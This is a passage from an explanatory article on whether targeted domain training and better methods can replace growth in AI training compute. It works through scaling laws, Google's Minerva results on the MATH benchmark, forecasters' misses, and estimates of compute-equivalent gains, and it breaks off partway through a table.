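# Scaling compute or training on the domain: how far targeted data and better methods can replace larger AI training runs

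## Compute, data and methods: what the question means

Developers can improve an AI system by training a larger model on more material, which takes more chips, electricity and money. They can also get more from a similar budget by choosing training material for the ability they want and improving their techniques. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks what goes into AI development, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. The question is how far the second approach can replace the first. For example, could a modest amount of extra training on mathematics or contract law give a model abilities it would otherwise get only from a training run ten or a hundred times larger?

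The answer matters to forecasters because many of them project AI progress from the growth of computation. It also matters to governments. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the large first stage of training is particularly sensitive to policies on access to computing resources. If small targeted runs could achieve the same results, those policies would affect less of AI progress.

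### Training compute

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters. In training, a computer runs the model on text, measures how badly it predicted each next token, and shifts every parameter slightly to improve the predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

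A simple rule gives the total. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about two operations per parameter for each token the model reads, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. That makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

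DeepMind's Chinchilla model, described in 2022, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for example, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The highest estimate that Our World in Data lists for any model is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026, which is some 1,600 times as much as Chinchilla.

Compute figures for recent models are uncertain. About half of the notable models in that database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, even an estimate labeled "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. So if a specialist model is reported to match a rival with five times its compute, that difference may be smaller than the error in the estimate, unless both developers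 have published their figures.

### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its compute. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss L fell as a power of the compute C, provided the developer divided the compute well between model size and data:

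L = (constant / C)^0.050

With an exponent that small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute if the trend held that far, but Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the paper that introduced Chinchilla, trained over 400 models and fitted a different form:

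L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data. The constants in the original paper were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) rebuilt much of the data from one of the original paper's charts, found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and estimated E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

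With those values the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.97. The floor accounts for 1.82 of this, which leaves about 0.16 that better training could remove. Ten times the compute, divided well between model size and data, removes about a third of that remainder, and each further tenfold increase removes about a third of what is then left. Halving the removable loss takes roughly fifty times the compute. A technique "worth five times the compute" removes only about a quarter of the removable loss, but achieving even that small change with more chips would have been very expensive.

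The two laws differ on how to divide a larger compute budget between model size and data. With ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would make the model 5.5 times larger and the data 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and traced part of the disagreement to a training setting that the earlier study had kept the same for runs of every length. They tested their rule by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0. Their rule works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers now use far more, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised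 Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter in recent production systems.

Both laws predict average error on general text, not whether a model can do a particular task such as drafting a contract. A small drop in average error may come with a large or a negligible change on a given task. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on kinds of text other than the training text. The loss was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with the loss on the training text as the models grew. If that pattern holds, general scaling lowers the error in every domain but not the extra loss specific to each domain, which domain training aims to reduce.

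### Where domain training can enter

A developer can aim training at one field or kind of task at several stages. The earliest is pretraining, the long stage in which the model learns to predict text of every kind, where the developer can change the mix of text. Chinchilla's mix was 45 percent web pages, 30 percent books and 4 percent computer code from GitHub, with the rest from news, Wikipedia and another web collection. Raising the share of code doesn't have to add compute, because the code can replace other text. But the model then trains on less of everything else, and the developer has to choose the mix before the expensive run begins.

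In continued pretraining, the developer takes a finished base model and resumes next-token training on text from the domain. By the six-times rule, training a model of Chinchilla's size on 20 billion further tokens of legal text takes about 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 1.4 percent of the compute for the original run. Midtraining is a similar method that mixes specialised text with the general text for a phase near the end of pretraining. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, treat continued pretraining as the extreme case of midtraining, with no general text. In their experiments on small models, keeping some general text worked better, even for performance inside the domain.

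Fine-tuning trains a model on examples of the desired behaviour, such as questions with worked answers. It usually uses far fewer examples than pretraining uses documents. It takes little compute, but it can take many hours of work if experts have to write the examples.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not need worked answers. The model attempts a problem, an automatic check compares the final number with the correct answer or runs the code, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. This suits mathematics and programming because such checks are easy to build there. The compute used is also less visible than in the earlier stages, since the model must generate every attempt before learning from it, at about two operations per parameter per token, and many attempts fail.

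In distillation, the developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. This is often fine-tuning in which the teacher, rather than a human expert, supplies the examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who used distillation to obtain highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from leading systems. The report also notes that distillation requires an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself advance the frontier.

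Developers usually combine several of these. According to the report, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from the stages after pretraining and from extra computation when the model is in use. That extra computation is not training, so a model that reasons for longer before it answers can score higher with no change to its training compute. A fair comparison of two training recipes therefore has to hold the computation used for answering fixed.

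### Why compute, methods and data are hard to separate

The safety report names compute, algorithmic advances and data as three inputs to progress. More compute means more arithmetic. Algorithmic advances, or better methods, get more ability from the same arithmetic by changing the network's design or the way training adjusts it. Better data means text or tasks from which a model learns more per token. Actual improvements usually involve more than one of the three.

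Chinchilla, for example, outperformed Gopher with about the same compute, so extra compute does not explain the gain. The gain could be credited to better methods, since the novelty was a rule for dividing the compute budget between model size and training data, or to data, since Chinchilla trained on over four times as much text.

A more basic difficulty is that, under the six-times rule, doubling the tokens at a fixed model size doubles the compute. A model trained on another 100 billion tokens of mathematics has therefore had both more mathematics and more training. To separate the two effects, researchers can train the same model on the same number of extra tokens of ordinary text as a control. Liu and colleagues did this with a one-billion-parameter model. After fine-tuning, the loss on Python code was 1.888 for the model that had a training phase with 20 percent code, compared with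 2.174 for the control, which had the same amount of general text. Since both had the same amount of training, the difference comes from the choice of data. Many published comparisons between a specialist model and its base have no such control.

Higher-quality data can also make up for having less of it. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added a quality score Q, between 0 and 1, to the Chinchilla formula, so that the data term becomes B/(D^β Q^γ). They tested this formula by deliberately corrupting datasets, so Q measures how clean the text is, not whether it is about the right subject, which is the main concern of domain training.

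The value of a dataset also depends on how much compute is used to train on it, so the same filter can help at one scale and hurt at another. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took a sample of about 670 million tokens of raw web text and made five filtered versions, the strictest of which kept about 2 percent. At small compute budgets, all five gave better results than the raw text. For models of 330 million parameters and up, with enough passes over the data, the raw text gave better results than all five. Extrapolating from runs on up to 10 billion tokens, the researchers estimate that a full web collection of 240 trillion tokens might overtake one standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about a thousand times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra, so filtering remains sensible for now, though the estimate rests on a long extrapolation.

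The gains from better methods also depend on compute and data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calls compute growth and efficiency gains "tightly coupled" because some innovations help more in larger training runs. An essay from Epoch AI argues that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress is really better data.

### The argument

The case for domain training as a substitute for growth in compute has five premises:

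1. Domain training yields gains worth large multiples of training compute.
2. It does so at small total cost.
3. The gains are real ability and not only higher benchmark scores.
4. The next general model does not soon overtake them.
5. Developers can repeat them across enough domains to matter.

Therefore progress can continue without the historical growth in compute.

The first two premises come from a well-known paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023). It reviewed techniques that developers apply after pretraining and estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most techniques were equivalent to over five times the training compute, and some to over twenty times, while the fine-tuning typically cost under 1 percent of the original run. Davidson and colleagues based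 these estimates on other people's published results and did not have high confidence in any single one. The techniques they reviewed also include prompting methods and tools, which are not domain training.

Premise 1 would be doubtful if controlled comparisons showed that two or three times as much general training worked as well as the domain training. It would also be doubtful if the gain from domain training shrank steadily as base models grew, because that would suggest that domain training only provides earlier what scale would provide anyway.

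The important word in premise 2 is "total". A fine-tuning run may cost 1 percent as much as the original training, but the total also includes the teacher model that produced the examples, the failed experiments and the experts' wages. Davidson and colleagues left human labour out of their estimates. A full account showing that such items used up a large share of the compute saved would be evidence against this premise. Somebody also paid for the base model, so cheap domain training on top of an expensive model does not show that expensive models are unnecessary.

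Benchmarks are the weak point of premise 3. Test questions leak into training data, and even without a leak, a developer can train on material that closely resembles the test. The premise would fail for any specialist model whose advantage disappeared on newly written questions or in practical work in the same field. Failure to improve in other fields would not count against the premise, since a narrow ability can still be real.

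Premise 4 follows partly from arithmetic. At the historical rate of growth, a gain worth five times the compute equals one year of scaling, and a gain worth twenty times equals about 22 months. Newer general models can therefore be expected to overtake older specialised ones. This alone doesn't show that scaling replaces domain training, because the developer can apply the same training to the newer model. A shrinking gap between each new general model and its own specialised version would be stronger evidence. If that gap stays open, a developer whose specialised model is overtaken only has to repeat the domain training, which takes little compute.

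Premise 5 seems the most open to challenge. Liu and colleagues found that the benefits were highly specific, and their mathematics mix left the loss on Python code unchanged. Davidson and colleagues likewise warn that such gains are often confined to a domain, whereas gains from compute tend to be general. Cost alone need not defeat the premise. Covering a hundred domains at 1 percent of the original bill each would only double that bill, while historical growth multiplies it by more than four in a single year. Supply is the harder constraint, since many fields have neither a large body of good text nor an automatic way to check answers. If successes never spread beyond mathematics and programming, that would count heavily against the premise.

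Even if all five premises hold, a one-time gain from domain training would not support the conclusion. Compute has historically grown fivefold every year, and to replace that growth, domain training would have to deliver a comparable gain every year, on top of its earlier gains. Less would be needed to support a weaker conclusion, such as that progress could continue with slower growth in compute, or in some fields but not others.

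## The mathematics benchmark that outran its forecasts

The best-known test case for this argument is a set of competition mathematics problems that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2021. Language models could barely solve them, and the researchers estimated that scaling alone would not change this at any practical model size. Professional forecasters also expected slow progress. Sixteen months after publication, the best score had risen from 6.9 to 50.3 percent, and more than half of the increase came from training an existing model further on mathematical text.

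### The MATH dataset and its extrapolation

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. One is to find how many different pairs of marbles can be chosen from one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the answer is seven. Every problem has a single final answer, so a program can mark it. For a rough human comparison, six university students each tried 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, missing the other two through arithmetic slips.

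The models did far worse. Hendrycks and colleagues trained four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 on extra mathematics exercises, fine-tuned them on 7,500 of the MATH problems and tested them on the other 5,000. The smallest, with 0.1 billion parameters, scored 5.4 percent, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9 percent. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored 5.2 percent with eight solved examples in its prompt and no extra mathematics training.

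Increasing the number of parameters fifteenfold had raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that accuracy would keep rising at this rate, which is just under 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. They estimated that a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to score 40 percent, since gaining 33 more points at that rate takes about 26 tenfold increases from 1.5 billion. They concluded that large gains would probably need new algorithms.

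That is a very long extrapolation from a fifteenfold range of model sizes, and it held the training data and methods fixed. A result in the same paper suggested that better data could help a lot. The extra exercises came from AMPS, a collection the group had built. It held over 100,000 problems from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million more that the group generated with 100 scripts in the mathematics software Mathematica. With AMPS, the 0.1-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 5.4 percent. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, fine-tuned on MATH but without AMPS, scored 5.2 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that AMPS helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters.

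The figure of 130 is fragile because the two scores differ by only about ten questions out of 5,000. The paper's results table also gives the larger model 5.6 percent rather than 5.2, which would put it slightly ahead. More generally, when accuracy hardly rises with model size, even a tiny improvement from data matches the effect of an enormous increase in size. Still, the suggestion that targeted data can substitute for model size was broadly correct.

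### What forecasters expected

Jacob Steinhardt, one of the creators of the MATH dataset, recounted in a talk, *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* (Steinhardt, 2022), that in 2021 his group commissioned forecasts of progress on several benchmarks through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. The forecasters' central estimates for the best MATH score were 12.7 percent in June 2022, 21 in 2023, 31 in 2024 and 52 in 2025. Steinhardt thought these were high. He had expected MATH to stay hard for years, and at least one person had told the group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

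On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast came due, Google released a model called Minerva that scored 50.3 percent. The forecasters had given almost no probability to a score that high. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, the exam benchmark on which Chinchilla beat Gopher. The best score there was 67.5 percent, and they had forecast 57.1. But progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberate attempts to fool them.

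Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were simply bad at this. The prizes were small, about $20 per question for the average participant, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range of outcomes they could enter. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety worked without the software limits and forecast the score for 2026 rather than 2022. Minerva's score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast, so Samotsvety had given roughly a one-in-four chance to a score that high by 2026. Steinhardt concluded that the progress really was surprising, and that most machine learning researchers would probably have done worse than the forecasters.

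By mid-2021, researchers had tried only a few approaches on MATH, all with poor results. In hindsight, those results gave forecasters almost no information about how well the next approach would work.

Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, listed what Minerva's developers changed. They used a far larger model, trained it on more mathematics, and kept formulas that earlier web collections had often discarded. They also prompted the model with worked solutions, so that it wrote out its reasoning before answering, and took the most common answer from many attempts. In 2021, writing out the steps had lowered the largest GPT-2's score from 6.9 to 5.3 percent, because early mistakes led to errors in the rest of the solution. A forecaster extrapolating from the 2021 results would have had good reason to leave this method out of the forecast.

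### How Google made Minerva

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) continued the pretraining of PaLM, Google's general language model, mainly on a collection of 38.5 billion tokens of mathematics. They did this with the 8, 62 and 540 billion parameter versions. About 21 billion of the tokens came from 1.2 million scientific papers on the preprint server arXiv, in LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas. The other 17.5 billion came from web pages that display mathematics. Web pages store formulas as code, and the programs that turn pages into training text had often deleted them. Lewkowycz and colleagues wrote a cleaning procedure that removed most of a page's code but kept its formulas. The papers and web pages made up 95 percent of the training mix, and general text from PaLM's original training data made up the rest.

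The larger models trained on fewer tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 164 billion, about four passes through the mathematics set, and the 62-billion-parameter model on 109 billion. The largest trained on only 26 billion, about two-thirds of one pass, which took about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP by the six-times rule. Steinhardt put the mathematics set at 5 percent of the size of PaLM's original training text, so the largest model's extra training was about 3 percent of its original run.

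Lewkowycz and colleagues tested each model on four benchmarks: MATH, 272 undergraduate problems from the free course materials of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the middle-school word problems in the GSM8k dataset, and the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU. The last column gives Minerva's score when it answered each problem many times and only its most common answer counted. On MATH, the largest model gave 64 answers per problem and the smaller ones gave 256.

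| Benchmark | Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| MATH | 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| MATH | 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| MIT courses | 8 billion | 1.5% | 7.7% | 12.5% |
| MIT courses | 62 billion | 5.9% | 12.9% | 23.5% |
| MIT courses | 540 billion | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% |
| GSM8k | 8 billion | 4.1% | 16.2% | 28.4% |
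| GSM8k | 62 billion | 33.0% | 52.4% | 68.5% |
| GSM8k | 540 billion | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |
| MMLU science | 8 billion | 22.0% | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| MMLU science | 62 billion | 39.1% | 53.9% | 63.5% |
| MMLU science | 540 billion | 58.7% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

### Dividing the 50.3 percent by cause

The largest PaLM model scored 8.8 percent on MATH before any extra training on mathematics. That training raised the score by 24.8 points to 33.6 percent, and voting over 64 answers raised it another 16.7 points to 50.3 percent.

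The starting score of 8.8 fits the 2021 extrapolation quite well. At just under 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size, a model with 540 billion parameters should have scored about 10 percent. The setups differ, since PaLM had neither the AMPS exercises nor fine-tuning on MATH, but Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have been roughly right about what size alone would do for this kind of model. The unexpected gains came from changing what they had held fixed. PaLM may also have been unusually weak at mathematics for its size. When Lewkowycz and colleagues tested davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest public model, it scored 19.1 percent, already above the forecast of 12.7, although nobody had published such a score.

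Lewkowycz and colleagues did not report a control model trained on the same amount of extra general text, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 24.8-point gain came from the mathematics and how much from training for longer. The missing control hardly matters at this size, because another 3 percent of general training would have changed PaLM very little. It matters more for the 8-billion-parameter model, whose extra training came to about a fifth of its original training, but general text is still very unlikely to have raised that model's score from 1.5 to 14.1 percent.

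Training on questions like those in the test doesn't explain the gain either. Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest PaLM on the MATH training problems, and its score rose from 1.5 to at most 5.6 percent, well short of the smallest Minerva's 14.1. The same fine-tuning didn't help that Minerva model, whose score fell to 13.4 percent at best. It had apparently already gained everything the practice problems could offer, and more, from training on broad mathematical text.

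The Minerva team also checked whether the model had memorised answers. They took the 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version solved most consistently, searched the mathematical web pages in the training data for similar text and read the 250 closest matches. None contained the test questions. When they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems the model had solved, its accuracy showed no clear drop. These checks were small, but they are consistent with the results on Poland's national mathematics exam of May 2022, which was newer than the training data. The largest Minerva scored 65 percent on that exam, and the 62-billion-parameter version scored 57 percent, the same as the national average the year before.

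A model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning. From a sample of 100 problems, the researchers estimated that about 8 percent of the 62-billion-parameter model's correct answers relied on faulty or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30 percent on the hardest problems. Excluding those answers would lower the scores somewhat but would not change the overall result.

Voting works because a model can give many different wrong answers to a problem but usually few correct ones, so its correct answers tend to agree. It added 16.7 points without further training, but it multiplied the computation used for answering by 64. Domain training alone therefore accounts for the rise from 8.8 to 33.6 percent, with one answer per problem in both cases.

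The division would also look different on an easier test. On the GSM8k word problems, mathematics training raised the largest model's score by only 2.3 points, from 56.5 to 58.8 percent. Other researchers had already reached 74.4 percent with the original PaLM by voting over 40 answers, and Minerva with voting scored 78.5 percent. Most of the improvement on those problems therefore needed no domain training. Presumably, PaLM could already do middle-school arithmetic but made inconsistent mistakes, which voting filters out, whereas competition problems require techniques that were rare in its training text.

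### Why scale still mattered

With one answer per problem, the smallest Minerva beat the largest PaLM on MATH, 14.1 percent to 8.8, with about one-sixtieth of the parameters. Model size still mattered, as Minerva's score rose from 14.1 percent at 8 billion parameters to 27.6 at 62 billion and 33.6 at 540 billion. Between the smallest and largest sizes, PaLM gained 7.3 points and Minerva gained 19.5, so increasing model size helped more after domain training than before it. Minerva's smaller gain from 62 to 540 billion parameters probably understates the value of size, because the largest model had trained on less than a quarter as many tokens as the 62-billion-parameter model.

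Training on mathematical text substantially improved even the largest model, with 540 billion parameters, on MATH, the hardest mathematics benchmark in the set. The gains were 12.6 points for the smallest model, 23.2 for the middle one and 24.8 for the largest. On the other tests, the largest model gained the least. In the same order, the gains were 13.6, 14.8 and 5.2 points on MMLU science and 12.1, 19.4 and 2.3 on GSM8k. The largest model may have gained less on these tests because its base model was already good at them or because it had a shorter period of mathematics training, but these results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

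Minerva is therefore good evidence for the argument's first premise, that domain training can yield gains worth large multiples of training compute. By the 2021 trend, size alone could never have raised PaLM's score from 8.8 to 33.6 percent. Minerva is weaker evidence that domain training can replace scale, because the relatively small amount of domain training reached 33.6 percent only because Google had already trained a 540-billion-parameter model.

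### MATH after Minerva

Minerva's approach was hard to repeat because its training data already included most of the mathematics available from its two sources. Steinhardt estimated in his July 2022 forecast that arXiv held only about 10 billion words of mathematics, or 20 billion tokens, and he did not expect large gains from collecting more web pages. He predicted a score of 73 percent for June 2023 and expected most of the increase to come from improvements in method, such as better prompts and better ways of choosing among answers.

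Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared that prediction with the result of 69.6 percent, which OpenAI researchers had reached by fine-tuning GPT-4 on just 1.5 billion tokens of mathematics. He put the gain over Minerva at 18 points (the scores differ by 19.3). He guessed that about 11 points came from GPT-4 being a larger general model trained on more data, with a better balance between model size and data, and another 8 from fine-tuning the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions. He subtracted about 1 point because it was trained on less mathematics text than Minerva. These are rough guesses because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data. If they are about right, general scaling contributed more to this advance than mathematics training did, the reverse of what happened with Minerva.

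Forecasts from Steinhardt and the public forecasting site Metaculus improved and came close on MATH, but others stayed too cautious even after Minerva. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI experts in a 2022 tournament gave a 21.4 percent probability to the MATH result that later occurred. Superforecasters, generalists with strong track records, gave it 9.3 percent.

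The best score on the MATH dataset had reached 94.8 percent by the start of 2025, according to the resolution of the Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). Hypermind forecasters had predicted in 2021 that it would be 52 percent by mid-2025. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 99.4 percent on a 500-problem subset. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), which uses a different sample of 500, ranks Google's Gemini 3 Pro first at 96.4 percent. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores no longer distinguish them, and it cautions that models may have trained on the questions, which have been public for years.

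In the Vals AI results, GPT OSS 20B, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, scored 94.2 percent. This result is far from the 2021 extrapolation, and the model is roughly one twenty-seventh the size of the largest Minerva. Models have since scored highly on harder tests too. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page of benchmark results, lists best scores of 100 percent on a mock version of one of the competitions from which MATH drew its problems and on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

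## Measuring a training gain in units of compute

Mathematics training raised the largest Minerva's score by 24.8 points on MATH and by 5.2 points on the science subjects of MMLU. It is hard to say how much bigger the first gain is, because a point may be harder to gain on one test than on the other. A common solution is to estimate how many times as much training compute would have produced the same rise. This ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain, and the first premise of the argument for domain training relies on it. But the ratio is easy to misread. The same published scores put the largest Minerva's compute-equivalent gain on MATH at 125 or 190,000, depending on how one assumes accuracy rises with compute.

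### The definition and its lower bound

Davidson and colleagues start from a model trained with compute C. An enhancement, such as further training on mathematics, raises its score to p\*. C′ is the compute the developer would have needed to reach p\* without the enhancement, by ordinary pretraining on general text. Then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement improved that score as much as five times the training compute would have. A gain of 1 means it had no effect, and a gain below 1 means it lowered the score. The definition assumes that the developer divides compute well between model size and data, since otherwise C′ would include wasted compute.

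The cleanest way to find C′ is to train the models. For Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, researchers built several known improvements into a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and compared the compute needed to reach the same loss with and without them. Another way is to fit a scaling law to ordinary runs and solve it for C. The experiments in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) used this method to measure damage from repeated training text. Their law for runs without repetition was:

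L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^−0.317

If a run with repeated text ends with 10 percent more removable loss than this formula predicts, an ordinary run could have matched it with about 26 percent less compute, so the gain is 0.74.

The published scores that Davidson and colleagues worked from usually cover only two or three model sizes. If a small model with the enhancement beats a large model without it, the plain model would need an unknown amount of additional compute to catch up, so dividing the large model's compute by the small model's gives only a lower bound on the gain. If the small model falls a little short, the same division gives an upper bound. For example, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8k and on MMLU science, so its gain on those tests was less than 9.

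### What the 2023 survey found

The survey's typical result was a gain above five for under 1 percent extra training compute, but results varied widely between enhancements. The table lists the enhancements that involved substantial further training or a trained helper model.

| Enhancement | Measured on | Gain | Extra training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on mathematics and science text (Minerva) | Mathematics | Over 67 | About 10% |
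| The same | Science and easier mathematics | About 5 | About 10% |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions to coding puzzles | Programming | Over 22 | About 0.04% |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | A range of tests | About 10 | About 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Facts, arithmetic, dates | Over 20 | About 0.1% |
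| Training a second model to pick the best of 100 answers | Word problems | Over 26 | About 0.05% |
| Fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences | Following instructions | Over 3,900 | About 0.3% |

Minerva is the clearest case of domain training here, and it took the most added compute of any enhancement in the survey. Its two mathematics figures come from different models. The bound of 67 is for the smallest Minerva, whose mathematics training added about a fifth to its compute, and the 10 percent is for the largest. Davidson and colleagues estimated the 10 percent by comparing about 710,000 chip-hours of mathematics training with 7.4 million for PaLM's original run. Counting arithmetic operations instead gives about 3 percent, presumably because the chips did less useful work per hour during the extra training.

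The gain of 3,900 is the least informative number in the table because it measures how often human raters preferred the model's responses, which is what the training optimised. The same training produced no gain on many standard language tests.

Researchers also tend to publish results on the tests where their method does well, and they are more likely to include a larger plain model for comparison when their own model beats it. Davidson and colleagues warn that, because of this selection, the highest figures may come from tests on which extra compute happened to help very little. They trust the estimates more in aggregate, but averaging can't remove a bias that all the estimates share.

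### Converting Minerva's scores

The smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, scored 14.1 percent on MATH, while PaLM with 540 billion scored 8.8 percent. According to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), the original training of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM, from which that Minerva was built, took 3.74 × 10²² FLOP. Training the 540-billion-parameter PaLM took 2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 67 times as much. The survey's bound comes from this comparison.

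The small model's compute total should also include its mathematics training. This covered 164 billion tokens, which by the six-times rule adds about 8.5 × 10²¹ FLOP and brings the total to 4.6 × 10²² FLOP. The large PaLM scored lower despite using 55 times as much compute.

PaLM's design inflates both ratios somewhat. Every size trained on 780 billion tokens, which gave the largest model only 1.4 tokens per parameter, far below the 20 or so that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. The Chinchilla formula implies that a better-proportioned model would have reached the same loss with about 60 percent of the compute. Correcting for this at both sizes lowers the bound from 67 to about 45. The adjustment is rough because the formula describes loss on a different collection of text, but the gain remains large.

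The gain is harder to measure for the largest Minerva, which scored 33.6 percent, because no PaLM model came close to that score without mathematics training. The only option is to extend PaLM's trend. From 62 to 540 billion parameters, PaLM's compute grew 8.65 times and its score doubled from 4.4 to 8.8 percent.

If accuracy rises in a straight line as compute multiplies, each further step of 8.65 times adds another 4.4 points. The missing 24.8 points take 5.64 steps:

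8.65^5.64 ≈ 190,000

The alternative is to assume that the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line. The odds are the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones. Accuracy then follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near zero, faster in the middle and slowly again near 100 percent. PaLM's odds went from 0.046 to 0.096, so one step multiplied them by 2.1. A score of 33.6 percent means odds of 0.506, which is 5.24 times higher again and takes 2.24 steps:

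8.65^2.24 ≈ 125

Training PaLM with 125 times its compute would have taken about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Training it with 190,000 times its compute would have taken about 500 times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Google could never have done the larger run, and there would not have been enough text for it. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* notes more generally that the training run implied by a very large gain can be purely fictional.

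### Which curve to trust

The S-shaped curve has better support than a straight line, which would eventually pass 100 percent and fits poorly on tests where scores stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly. *Universal scaling law* (2026) cites several studies that found S-shaped relations between training scale and benchmark accuracy in pretraining and reinforcement learning.

There is more than one S-shaped curve, however. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a different formula, in which Q is accuracy and A and α are constants for each test:

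−log Q = A / C^α

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their formula to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve tests, the predictions were off by an average of 2 percentage points. The formula gives a gain of about 980 when applied to PaLM's two scores. But that is far beyond the range they tested, and the formula assumes a fixed number of tokens per parameter, which PaLM didn't have.

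PaLM's third score, 1.5 percent at 8 billion parameters, fits neither of the first two assumptions well. On the straight-line view, the trend was getting steeper, since a tenfold increase in compute added about 3.3 points between the two smaller models and 4.7 between the two larger ones. On the log-odds view, the trend was flattening. If the odds had kept growing as fast as they did between the two smaller models, PaLM would have needed only about 20 times the compute to reach 33.6 percent. The flattening may be partly because the largest model had too little training text.

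On MATH, the gain for the largest Minerva was probably more than 20 and could have been in the hundreds. Three scores are too few to narrow the estimate further. Davidson and colleagues used a straight line for their point estimates and called some of the results "implausibly high". One of these was 1,700 on MATH, apparently for the smallest Minerva, and adding voting raised it to 1.2 million.

### How the figure changes with the test and the model

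For the largest Minerva, the log-odds method gives these gains on the four tests:

| Test | PaLM, 62 billion | PaLM, 540 billion | Minerva, 540 billion | Gain |
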